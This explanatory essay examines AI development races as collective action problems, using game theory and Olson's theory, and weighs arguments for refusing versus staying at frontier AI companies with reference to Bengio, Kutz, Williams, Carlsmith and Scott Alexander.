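# Individual responsibility and collective action problems in technology development

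## What a collective action problem is, and when technology development is one

In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and the result is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. Overfishing is a familiar example. Each crew earns more by catching more fish, but when every crew does so, the stock collapses. Technology development can take the same form. Companies or governments may all prefer to build a powerful system slowly, with plenty of testing, but each may hurry because it expects to lose out to any rival that hurries first. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now the most debated example.

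Suppose a researcher at a company that trains large AI models thinks her field is moving too fast for anyone to check properly what it is building. She could resign, turn down one project, or stay and argue for more testing. But several thousand other people have her skills, her employer has rivals, and she suspects that the next model will come out in roughly the same month whatever she does. Whether her choice matters depends a good deal on what sort of problem she is in. Economists and game theorists have described several sorts, with quite different implications for her.

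### Why groups fail to get what all their members want

The standard account of collective action problems comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and agree about the goal. Many social scientists before him had assumed that they would, much as a single person acts on his own interest.

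His reason is that groups usually want shared benefits (economists call them public goods), such as a higher price for wheat, a tariff or a system of law and order. Once such a benefit exists, nobody can feasibly keep any member of the group from enjoying it. A member who helps pay for it bears the full cost of her contribution but receives only a share of the gain, and she would still receive a share if she paid nothing. So each member does better by free-riding, that is, by enjoying the benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

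Olson expressed the exception to this as an inequality. If a benefit is worth V to the whole group and costs C, a member who receives a fraction F of the gain profits from buying it alone when F × V is greater than C. Suppose a thousand software firms would together gain $10 million from a security test that costs $1 million. If the firms are all the same size, each would gain only $10,000, so none will buy the test alone. But if one firm is large enough to receive a fifth of the gain, it would get $2 million and have reason to buy the test even if the other 999 pay nothing.

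Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". He observed that the largest member carries far more than its share of the cost, and called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He thought it might explain why big countries pay so much of the bill for alliances such as NATO. Even a privileged group gets too little of what it wants, because the large member stops paying when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar in return, ignoring the benefit to everyone else.

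Olson divides groups without a dominant member into two classes. An "intermediate" group is small enough for members to notice when one of them stops contributing, and they may react. Theory alone cannot predict whether such a group will get its shared benefit. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices what any one member does, and Olson says categorically that voluntary, self-interested action will fail there. He argues that as a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, no small subset gains enough to make providing it for everyone worthwhile, and the cost of organising everybody rises.

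Selective incentives get a latent group to act. These are rewards or penalties that individuals receive depending on whether they contributed. Examples include taxes enforced by the courts, compulsory union membership, and, as a gentler incentive, the cheap insurance that a professional association sells to its members.

Olson observed that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and supply something nobody can do without. This is serious evidence against relying on conscience instead of incentives, but it concerns steady payments from millions of people. Olson himself thought his theory was not particularly useful for philanthropic and religious groups, and a researcher who gives up a salary on principle may be more like a member of such a group than like a taxpayer.

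One of Olson's critics suggested that a large group could ask every member to sign a pledge, and drop the plan unless nearly all of them signed. Olson replied that a member still gains by not signing unless her signature decides the matter, and that if every signature is necessary, each member can hold out for a bribe. Any proposal for conditional commitments, which are promises to act that bind only if enough others make the same promise, must answer this objection.

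The AI industry's engineers and researchers number many thousands and look like a latent group. Many engineers also hold shares in their employer, which amounts to a selective incentive against cooperating. The frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are few and watch each other closely, so they look like an intermediate group.

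### Two games between two developers

Because there are so few companies, each has to think about what the others will do, and game theory is the natural tool for analyzing their choices. Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to race or to be careful, testing thoroughly and delaying release when necessary. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting everything it cares about.

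| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |
| One races, the other is careful | racer 4, careful rival 0 | racer 3, careful rival 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. Suppose two rival developers can each race or be careful. If the other developer is careful, racing gives 4 points and care gives 3. If the other races, racing gives 1 and care gives 0. So both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. If p is the probability that the other developer will be careful, care gives 3p points on average and racing gives 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Racing is therefore better by one point however confident each developer is in the other, even if the other is certain to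 be careful.

In the assurance game, each player wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will. A developer whose rival is careful gets 4 from being careful too and only 3 from racing, perhaps because a botched system would hurt the winner as well. But it may race out of fear that its rival will, since it then gets 0 from being careful and 2 from racing. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, care is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Care is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, or when p is above 2/3.

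Two developers with the second set of payoffs can still end up racing, an outcome neither wanted. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will be careful, both race, and each then sees its suspicion confirmed. Better information about each other's intentions could end the race, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they would keep racing even with that information.

That conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma assumes the game is played once. Suppose each round may lead to another, and each developer stays careful until the other races, then races in every later round. A developer that races first gets 4 now and 1 in each later round, while one that stays careful gets 3 every round. With these payoffs, staying careful is the better choice if the chance of a further round is above 1/3. Repetition can therefore give the prisoner's dilemma a structure more like the assurance game's,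 as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. But they add that very rapid progress in AI would make the contest more like a single round, and that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping to an agreement. If they can't, the threat of retaliation does little to deter breaches.

### What makes cooperation likelier

All three researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, and they wanted to find what a company, a regulator or anyone else could change so that developers would cooperate on safety. They derived five factors that favour care from the general form of the games above, in which a player compares the average value of care with the average value of racing.

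- High trust: each developer is more confident that the other will be careful.
- Shared upside: mutual care is worth more to both.
- Low exposure: a developer that is careful alone loses less by it.
- Low advantage: a developer that races alone gains less by it.
- Shared downside: mutual racing is worse for both.

The payoffs above give a rough idea of each factor's effect. In the assurance game, moving any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction that favors care (say, from 0 to 1 for the developer that is careful alone) lowers the level of trust needed from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-point change makes care equal to racing for only one of the rival's two choices, and never better. Raising the value of mutual care from 3 to 5 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where trust matters. A penalty of 1.5 on anyone who races has a stronger effect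 because it lowers both payoffs for racing, which makes care the better choice whatever the rival does.

Familiar institutions work through these same factors. Customers who pay more for safe products raise the shared upside and lower a careful firm's exposure, while fines and lawsuits reduce a reckless firm's advantage. Companies can also build trust themselves by being open about their plans. Both trust and distrust tend to reinforce themselves, since a developer that visibly trusts its rival less gives the rival reason to do the same. Similarly, Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they care only about profit, a simplifying assumption they use but say they do not believe, can be self-fulfilling. In the assurance game, a developer convinced that its rivals will always race has good reason to race first.

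### When technology development fits the description

Theorists disagree about how much the term should cover. An older definition, which Jon Elster derived from Thomas Schelling's work, requires that each party do better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. This includes the prisoner's dilemma but excludes the assurance game. Askell and colleagues require only that not cooperating seem best to each party given what it expects the others to do. Their definition is more useful for technology, because two companies that fail to cooperate out of mutual suspicion have a problem worth solving whichever game they are in.

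Still, a rush to develop a technology is a collective action problem only if several conditions hold. One is that developers gain by being first. They often do, through patents, scarce talent and customers who find it hard to switch, but some research on ordinary markets finds that late entrants do better because they can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes. If that held for AI, the pressure to cut corners would be much weaker. Askell and colleagues concede this and describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

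The developers themselves must also prefer the outcome in which everyone is careful. People overlook this condition more often than the others. If a company thinks the dangers are negligible, or if the harm would fall entirely on strangers, it may be content to race even when all its rivals race too. The public then has a grievance, as a town does against a factory that pollutes its river, but the companies have no shared problem that talks between them could solve. Reassuring such a company about its rivals' intentions would not make it more careful, because it needs a reason to care about the harm or a penalty for causing it.

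Finally, there is a collective action problem only if outside pressure has not already removed the temptation to cut corners. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, but they do not generally compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and the market have made safety failures expensive for the firms that cause them. They argue that all three put less pressure on AI companies, partly because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is and partly because the harm may fall on people who never bought it. The law has changed since they wrote this in 2019.

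When a group solves its collective action problem, it can hurt people outside the group. A price war hurts the competing firms but helps their customers, which is why competition law forbids firms from agreeing to end one. AI developers who agreed to slow down would have to show that their agreement also benefits people outside their companies.

AI development could be a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Nobody has measured the payoffs, and they depend heavily on what developers believe. A company that expects the winner to dominate the market for decades will see a prisoner's dilemma, while one that expects a rushed system to be a disaster for its maker as well will see an assurance game, even if both face the same rival. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) groups AI governance with overgrazed commons, rivalry between states and bank runs as cases that meet all five of its conditions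 for coordination failure, but these cases are not all the same game. A depositor in a sound bank is content to leave her money there as long as the others do, while a herder on a common gains from adding an animal whatever the others do. De Neufville's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which summarizes a paper he wrote with Seth Baum, distinguishes more carefully between two kinds of problem that are both frequent in AI: coordination problems, such as agreeing on shared platforms, where individual and collective interests mostly coincide, and competitive races, where they conflict.

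### Sums, weakest links and best efforts

Even when everyone's interests are clear, one person's influence depends on how separate efforts combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways they can combine, and Varian later applied these to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

Some benefits depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. When people test software for security holes, for example, each extra tester may find a few more. Other benefits, called weakest-link goods, depend on the party that contributes least. *The Economics of Information Security* gives the example of a program's correctness, which a single careless programmer can ruin no matter how good the rest of the team is. A ban on a dangerous technology is also a weakest-link good if it fails as soon as one capable party ignores it. Still other benefits depend on the best single effort.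 When one team publishes a repair for a flaw in a widely used program, everyone can install it, and the inferior repairs that other teams were working on add nothing.

The temptation to free-ride differs sharply between these cases. Where efforts add up, Varian shows in a simple model that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others do none. This is an extreme form of Olson's "exploitation of the great by the small". With a weakest-link good, a party that shirks lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, so each wants to match the others' effort, up to the level at which more effort stops being worth its cost. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the limit for all.

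In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks takes the simplest version of a weakest-link good, an assurance game, from a textbook. Each of two players can contribute by giving up 1 unit, and each receives 2 units if both contribute. Contributing makes sense if the other player is more than 50% likely to contribute. As the number of players grows, contributing becomes harder to justify. Suppose each of the others is 90% reliable, independently. With six others, the chance that all of them contribute is about 53%, so it is still worth joining in. With seven, it is about 48%, and a sensible player stays out even though everyone is willing to contribute and nearly everyone is dependable.

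Experiments support part of this. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most where only the best effort counts, and their results strongly confirmed this. However, their players moved in sequence, whereas AI developers often have to guess what others will contribute. In Varian's model, moving in sequence removes the bad outcomes from the weakest-link case because a player who can see the first contribution no longer has to guess.

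Brooks also questions how many real cases are weakest-link goods. In Hirshleifer's example, each inhabitant of an island builds a stretch of dyke, and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. Brooks points out that a worried islander could build a wall around all of his own land. He would pay more but would no longer depend on his neighbours. The same caution applies to AI. A bank can harden its own computers against attacks that use a rival country's models, and to that extent its safety is not a weakest-link good. The term still applies to safety from dangers that private defences cannot keep out.

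An extra month the researcher spends on testing adds to the total effort on safety. If she finds and publishes a better way to make models safe, every company can use it, including those that would never have agreed to slow down. Her refusal to build a dangerous system contributes to a weakest-link good, and by itself it does not stop a rival from building one.

### Blame and duty

People often confuse two questions when they ask whether a technology developer is responsible for what her field does. One is whether she is to blame, which concerns what she did, what she knew at the time and what choice she had. The other is about forward-looking responsibility, a duty about what comes next, which depends more on what she is now able to do.

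Blame for a problem and a duty to help fix it do not always go together. An engineer who helped build a system before anybody understood its dangers may deserve no blame, but she may still have a duty to help contain it because she is one of the few people who know how it works. Another engineer who hid a serious fault years ago and has since left the field deserves blame, but there may be little he can do now except tell the truth about it.

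Collective action problems widen the difference between being to blame for an outcome and having a duty to act on it now. A structural explanation traces an outcome to incentives, rules and competition instead of the character of the people involved. The games above are simple structural explanations, in which two decent developers race because of their payoffs. That may reduce the blame they deserve, but it hardly removes it, since a company can help create the pressure it later uses as an excuse. Nor does it show that they have no duties now. If anything, a person who understands that the payoffs are the problem knows what to try to change.

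People disagree about what an individual should do. Some hold that each person should refuse to help build what she believes is harmful, whether or not anyone else refuses. Others hold that careful people should stay and do the work because of replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if they didn't. A third camp, which draws on formal models of technology races, holds that only rules binding everyone, such as laws, treaties and union contracts, can change the outcome. And some hold that the individual's duty is to organise others, so that together they can achieve the restraint that none of them could achieve alone.

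## The view that each person should refuse to take part

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, wrote an open letter to people who build AI, making a version of the case for refusing. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026) to the researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. His request is milder than the title suggests. He wants each reader to consider honestly whether she wants to belong to an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink. He says he is not judging those who stay, and he grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He therefore concludes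 that people who truly put safety first should leave.

### Bengio's confession and his alternative

Much of the letter is about Bengio himself. He writes that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the catastrophic risks were remote and that somebody else would find a fix in time. He stopped when ChatGPT showed him that the field was much closer than he had assumed to very capable systems that nobody knew how to control. In a similar account to Fortune (2026) in January, he called his earlier thinking "motivated cognition". Leaders of the AI companies had told him they shared many of his concerns but believed they had to stay at the frontier to do any good. Money probably makes such reasoning easier. Anthropic's stock market listing had just made many of its employees millionaires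 when he spoke to CBS News for *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* in November 2026.

All this gives a researcher reason to distrust her own excuses, but it doesn't show that they are false, since people can have selfish motives for believing true things. Bengio also has a stake, because he runs an organisation that wants to hire the people he is addressing. An older forum post, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, bluntly told employees that they were deceiving themselves and should quit. One commenter compared this to telling an unbeliever that he already knows Jesus is God and resists only because he is attached to sin. Such appeals assume that the right answer is obvious and that the listener is avoiding it, and both assumptions are often wrong. Bengio's letter is less open to this complaint because the self-deception he describes is mainly his own.

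Bengio does not want people to leave and then do nothing. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that won't scheme and will respect human safety instructions. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that it has CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, and Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more. He writes that LawZero and similar organisations lack time and people. He also wants treaties and democratic safeguards, but he doubts that governments will regulate enough in time, and individuals can leave now.

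A researcher who moves to LawZero may do some good there even if her old employer replaces her within a week, but that depends on whether LawZero's methods work. Philosophers have offered grounds for refusing to take part that don't depend on the consequences.

### Accountable without making a difference

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, developed his theory of complicity partly around the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part in the raids, which Kutz considers inhumane and strategically worthless. There were so many aircraft that the city would have burned in much the same way without any one of them. Each airman could therefore truthfully tell a survivor that staying on the ground would not have helped. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* traces the puzzle to two assumptions that most people grow up with. One is that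 a person is accountable for a harm only if he made a difference to it, and the other is that he is accountable only if he could have controlled whether it happened. Together they imply that none of the airmen is accountable for the firestorm.

Kutz gives up both assumptions when people act together. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), he holds each airman accountable for the raid because each meant to play a part in it. His principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), is that a person who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make". In another of his examples, one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for their picnic, and either can later say "we had a picnic". In the same sense, an airman can say "we burned Dresden", and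 an engineer can say "we built it" about a dangerous model they helped train.

People in such jobs often describe them more narrowly. Kutz imagines Miriam, who has pacifist leanings but does university research that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. "I only work in the lab," she says. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she could not plausibly go on believing otherwise. Pauer-Studer thinks he relies too much on psychology, because some people rationalise so well that they feel no strain. She asks instead whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution behind it. A basketball player can commit fouls and still be a basketball player, but he cannot reject the rules that define the game. Similarly, an employee whose role exists only because her company is racing to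 train larger models can't coherently call herself a bystander, even if she feels no strain.

The theory applies less clearly to AI than to Dresden. The raids killed thousands of people, whereas the catastrophe that refusers fear hasn't happened and may never happen. Refusers can reply that knowingly exposing people to a grave risk without their consent is wrong even if no harm follows, just as drunk driving is wrong even if the driver hits nobody. But the strength of this reply depends on how grave the risk is, which no theory of complicity can settle. The theory also fits a single company better than a race between companies. Colleagues act together, but rival companies have no shared plan, so a researcher is complicit in what her employer does but not clearly in the race as a whole.

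Some philosophers think Kutz set causation aside too quickly. If two arsonists each light a fire big enough to destroy a house, both have helped to burn it down, although neither made a difference to whether it burned. By the same reasoning, the airmen helped to cause the firestorm, and "it would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse even if we ignore what they intended.

Whichever account is right, an airman who refused to bomb Dresden would have had no part in the massacre, but the city would still have burned. Kutz gives him a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with protecting anyone.

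### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams presented an even harder case for this view, in which refusing seems to make the outcome worse. In the passage that *Bernard Williams and Moral Dilemmas* quotes, George has just taken a PhD in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is damaging all of them. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man says he isn't too keen on them either, but if George turns the job down, it will go to someone without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously.

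So if George accepts, his family is better off and the weapons arrive more slowly. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, therefore implies that he should take the job. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* quotes Williams making this point. Williams thinks the theory is wrong here, and Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates two of his objections. One concerns negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George would then have to answer for the zealous chemist's work much as if it were his own. Williams puts more stress on the other objection, which concerns integrity, a person's ability to act from the commitments that make him who he is. George's opposition to these weapons is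 more than a preference he can trade for a salary, and it would hardly be a commitment if he had to drop it whenever someone else's plans changed which act had the best consequences.

An AI researcher is in a similar position when she hears that somebody less careful will replace her if she leaves. But integrity gives her a reason to refuse only if she has a commitment that the work would violate. A chemist who sees nothing wrong with nerve gas can help make it without compromising his integrity, and an engineer who thinks the danger from AI is imaginary can likewise help build AI. This probably would not have bothered Williams, because he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants a whole profession to refuse.

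Critics also call refusals like George's self-indulgent. They say he protects his own moral purity while the people whom the weapons may kill bear the consequences. George can answer that he is objecting to the weapons and isn't thinking about his own purity. This is a fair reply to the charge of vanity, but the zealous chemist is still doing the work that George refused.

Williams thought that other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion story, a man is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers a traveller named Jim the chance to save nineteen of them by shooting one himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was right that Jim should shoot, but denied that this was as obvious as utilitarianism implies. Someone who refuses to work on AI must therefore explain why her case is more like George's than Jim's. She can reasonably answer that Jim can see the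 nineteen people he would save, whereas the benefit of George taking the job depends on a guess about how hard another chemist would work. The benefit of staying at an AI company usually depends on a similar guess. Yet if she is right about the danger, far more lives are at stake than in either story.

### If everyone reasoned alike

Immanuel Kant held that a person should act only on a principle that she could will everyone to follow. Someone might act on the principle "I will help to build this, though I think nobody should, because someone else will if I don't." Suppose a dangerous project needs 200 people, and 850 of the 1,000 people with the right skills think nobody should build it. If all 850 refuse, only 150 candidates remain and the project is 50 people short. If all 850 follow the principle instead, the project fills every post, mostly with people who object to it. Each of these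 objectors is right that someone else would have taken the job, but in most cases that person would have been another objector following the same principle.

Bengio's letter applies a version of this argument to companies. He says each American company believes it must win because it alone would use the technology morally. They can't all be right, and if they all act on that belief, they create the race they all say they fear. The argument is powerful because it holds even if nobody involved has bad intentions.

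The argument describes a world in which the others comply, but they may not. If one of 1,000 candidates refuses, 999 remain for 200 posts. Even if 700 object and all of them refuse, the project can fill every post from the other 300. It could also raise salaries or train newcomers. When restraint is a weakest-link good, success depends on the people who worry least, and an argument that begins from worry won't persuade them. The letter itself cites the American plan of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first, even though each could have willed that both leave.

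Whether a person could will that everyone follow her principle also depends on how she words it. A worried researcher might choose "stay wherever someone more reckless would replace me, and push for caution". If everyone like her did that, cautious people would fill the companies, and she could readily will that. A refuser can reply that these cautious people could then choose not to build the technology, and that if they built it anyway, their caution wouldn't be achieving much.

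The universalisation argument therefore fails as a forecast, but it still works as a test of fairness. Someone who says the field should stop, but keeps working because it hasn't, is asking others to do what she won't do herself.

### The refusers' replies

People who refuse can argue that their refusal matters because it may set an example. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, describing colleagues who had more or less resigned themselves to the race. If that attitude keeps people in their jobs, seeing someone leave might weaken it. In the assurance game, players cooperate once they are confident enough in the others, so each public refusal could make the next a little easier. A commenter under the forum post called its appeal "moral rather than practical", and the reply was that a moral appeal can have a practical outcome.

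Refusing to take part may influence others by example, but only if they notice the refusal and are in a position to follow it. Somebody who quietly ignores a recruiter's email sets no example. And a person whose real reason for refusing is the effect on others ought to stay if staying would affect them more. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in 1944, and his colleagues finished the bomb without him. His admirers do not consider his departure a failure, as they would have to if its only purpose had been to change his colleagues' minds.

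A stricter defender of refusal says that the objection about outcomes is irrelevant. Most people believe that the duty not to do harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. Declining to give a kidney to a dying stranger is usually not wrong, but killing someone to give their kidneys to two dying strangers is murder, even though it saves more lives than it takes. Nor can a hired killer defend himself by saying that the client would have hired someone else. If helping to build a gravely dangerous system counts as doing harm, then "someone else would have built it" is no better as a defence. The duty not to do harm is also more practical, because a person can fulfil it immediately and alone, without a treaty or trust in a rival, whereas she may be unable to stop the whole industry.

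Still, the distinction is harder to defend when the stakes are very large, as Jim's case suggests. If AI might kill all eight billion people alive, a researcher who lowers the chance of that by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. A greater danger therefore makes it more serious to take part, but it also strengthens the case for doing whatever reduces the danger, perhaps from inside the project. Refusers can't avoid this problem by playing down the danger, because their view starts from the premise that the project is gravely dangerous.

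Their best answer draws on Bengio's confession. Nobody can measure a reduction of one in a million, and a well-paid person who has to estimate whether her own job is helping to save the world will probably estimate generously. She may do better to follow a firm rule against taking part than to trust a calculation she is badly placed to make. They seem right to distrust most people's private calculations. But a rule of always leaving can also do harm if it is wrong, and she could ask someone with no stake in the answer to check her reasoning before she decides.

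### Who would have to refuse

The view applies most clearly to capabilities researchers, whose job is to make models more powerful. A researcher who believes that more powerful models are gravely dangerous is contributing to the project intentionally and against her convictions, and she would presumably like everyone else in her position to stop.

People disagree about whether safety researchers should also refuse. In the CBS News interview, Bengio said that even the people working on safety inside the companies "in some ways, are contributing" to the race. His claim has some merit, because reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and then helped turn chatbots into products that companies could sell. Pauer-Studer's question about coherence helps to distinguish between kinds of safety work.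 A researcher who studies how existing models work could carry on if her employer stopped training larger ones, but one whose tests clear each new model for release could not, and she looks more like Miriam. Even so, she may be the person who blocks a bad release, and Bengio's own letter describes access to information and resources as a real reason to stay.

LawZero also builds AI, so Bengio can't mean that nobody should work on advanced AI. He told CBS News that one danger is that others can copy the companies' methods, and they might copy LawZero's too. He must think that LawZero's designs are different enough to be safe, which is a technical claim that other researchers can test.

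Kutz has an example that fits suppliers fairly well. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they go into land mines as well as ordinary consumer goods. Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he dislikes its aims. A chip designer is in a similar position if, as Bengio says, most computing power now goes into training future models instead of running existing ones. In *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, Lawson (2013) starts from Kutz's principle and argues for widening it. A wider principle would make more people complicit, and if they include the electrician who wires a data centre, calling someone complicit may not give much guidance. Kutz answers that anyone who participates is accountable in some form, but the blame they deserve depends on their position. The chief scientist and the electrician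 could both be complicit and still deserve very different amounts of blame.

Investors differ in how directly they contribute to what a company builds. One who buys newly issued shares gives the company money for chips and salaries. One who buys existing shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, and if she later sells them in protest, somebody else will buy them within seconds. A venture capitalist with a seat on the board can say "we built it" almost as truly as an engineer can, but a retired teacher whose pension fund holds a few shares could hardly say so.

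### What refusers claim about conduct and about outcomes

In its strongest form, the view holds that it is wrong to help build what one believes to be gravely dangerous, even if nobody else ever refuses and refusing does not delay the system's release. This is a claim about a person's own conduct, so it does not depend on how quickly companies can replace people who leave.

The only claim refusers need to make about outcomes is that a project stops if enough of the people it depends on refuse. Bengio also thinks that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, that sufficient regulation won't arrive in time, and that LawZero can offer a safer path if enough people join it. Any of these additional claims could turn out to be false. If LawZero's approach failed, his advice to move there would lose most of its force, but an engineer who kept building systems she thought might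 kill people would be just as complicit. If a researcher who stayed did make a system safer, a strict refuser would have to say that she did some good but should still have left.

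## The view that careful people should stay and do the work

A reader who thought AI was more likely than not to kill everyone objected to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, the forum post that told AI company employees to quit. The reader argued that a worried researcher's replacement would probably be almost as good at making models more powerful, but would care far less about the danger. The reader thought humanity would probably have a better chance if the worried researcher stayed, because many employees together might one day persuade their bosses to pause, or at least to move a lot of resources from capabilities to safety.

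Someone who argues this way can agree with people who refuse to work on the project about how dangerous it is, and even that nobody should have started it. She disagrees with them about who would replace her if she left.

### The argument step by step

The reasoning runs as follows.

1. Companies will build the technology whether or not a given person helps.
2. If she leaves, someone else will fill her post.
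3. Her replacement will be less careful than she is.
4. So the outcome will be better if she stays.

The conclusion needs two more assumptions, which people seldom state. The first is that a careful person in her post can make the result safer. This is plausible if she decides whether a model has passed its tests, but much less so if she maintains the cooling system for the servers. The second is that she could not do more good elsewhere. If she could do more at a government institute that tests models, doing some good at the company would not be enough to justify staying.

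Being hard to replace also gives some researchers a reason to leave and others a reason to stay. If a company cannot replace a researcher whose work makes its models more powerful, the project slows when she leaves, which is what she wants. But a safety researcher who cannot be replaced leaves behind work that nobody else will do. The argument for staying is therefore harder to make for capabilities researchers, because it works only if they would almost certainly be replaced, and by someone noticeably more reckless.

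In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover resisted the old excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will." He also resisted the related excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to count, using a story about bandits. The first excuse shows at most that a person does no harm by taking part. People who argue for staying claim more, that a careful person does good by taking part. If a chemist believes only that another chemist would make the same gas just as quickly, that belief gives him no reason to make it. He has a reason only if the other chemist would do something worse, as the older man in Bernard Williams's story of George says the other chemist would.

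### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith took a job of this kind after years of thinking about the danger of AI. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, from the start of 2019 until late 2025, when he left for Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said that he would help design the "character/constitution/spec" of Claude, the company's AI model. The spec describes how Claude should behave and what it should value. He argued, while saying he was quite uncertain, that working inside a frontier company might now be the most useful thing he could do for safety. He still believed that AI might destroy humanity, and he still supported restraint in making it more powerful.

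Carlsmith's case depends less than the forum reader's on the assumption that a replacement would be reckless. If millions of people use Claude, and later versions do much of the world's work, whoever writes its specification has unusual influence over how it behaves, so Carlsmith only has to believe he would write it somewhat better than the next candidate.

He also acknowledged that money might distort his incentives. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and he already owned public stocks that rise and fall with the AI industry. He planned to keep his spending and commitments low enough to be comfortable leaving the company or watching its shares lose their value, but he admitted that some risk remained. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he felt comfortable taking shares at all, arguing that somebody in such a job should make sure he does not personally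 lose huge sums if his own evaluation suggests that further training or deployment is unsafe.

The reader seems right about this. Carlsmith could have refused the shares and still done the job, and his later judgments would have been easier to trust. Some of the problem would have remained, since a person can also grow attached to a salary, to colleagues and to the belief that his work matters.

Others objected to Carlsmith taking the job on any terms. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. She told Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that she had called Carlsmith a sellout, and added, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." Her statement settles the disputed question by definition. If Carlsmith's work makes Claude less likely to do something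 terrible, he is serious about safety in the sense that matters to the people Claude might otherwise have harmed.

### Working for a pause while preparing for its failure

The dispute intensified in the autumn of 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for a position he thought was spreading among people who worry about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition. Under this definition, companies that take alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to) seriously must stop, whether or not they expect the race to go on without them. Employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and even if they think their company is better than its rivals. Countries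 that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for others, so the United States, for example, should stop even if it expects China to continue.

Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A and thinks would be the best outcome, so he is not defending the race. In an earlier Astral Codex Ten dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause keeps explaining that he wants a verifiable mutual agreement with China, while his opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause that nobody has proposed. The supporter says he doesn't think a unilateral pause would work either.

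Plan C is Alexander's name for everything that might still go well without a global pause. Vitalik Buterin, a critic of the plan, summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Companies that take alignment seriously first race to get as far ahead as they can of those that don't. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and focus entirely on making one system safe. They release that system at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up. Alexander had described the first step years earlier in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argued that few technologies are really races, but that AI might be one because companies that care about alignment might want to reach the dangerous point before companies that don't.

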